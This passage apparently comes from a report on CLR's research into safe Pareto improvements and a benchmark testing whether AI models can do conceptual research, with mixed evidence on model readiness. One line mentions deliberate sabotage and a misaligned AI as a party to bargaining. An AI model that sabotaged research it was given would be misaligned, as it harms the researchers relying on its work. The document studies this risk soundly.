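Better AI assistants might make it sensible to wait. If a model will soon be able to do a year of conceptual research in a day, human effort now could be largely wasted. DiGiovanni responds that people should work now on questions that affect decisions in the near future, such as which early commitments would rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni would leave less urgent or less tractable questions, such as how an AI system's attitude to decision theory affects its incentive to use an SPI, for AI assistants.

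CLR's benchmark is meant to show which tasks a model can do alone and where a person should check the work. One task is to tell valid and important objections from ones that only sound plausible. Another is to reproduce results about SPIs that CLR has not published. A model can't have read these results, but CLR's researchers know them, so they can check its work against known answers, which this kind of research usually lacks.

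CLR also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle flaws. DiGiovanni worries more about these arguments than about deliberate sabotage, because an SPI should benefit every party, including a misaligned AI. For now he intends to keep the benchmark inside CLR instead of offering it to AI companies as a training target, since better conceptual reasoning could also have dangerous uses.

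The evidence on whether models are ready is mixed. GPT-5 came fairly close to the experts at rating individual critiques in 2025, but a year later most leading models still did about as well as chance at choosing between research proposals. Cooper and colleagues found that letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference to its ratings. In TASTE, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and was the only model to improve in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried.
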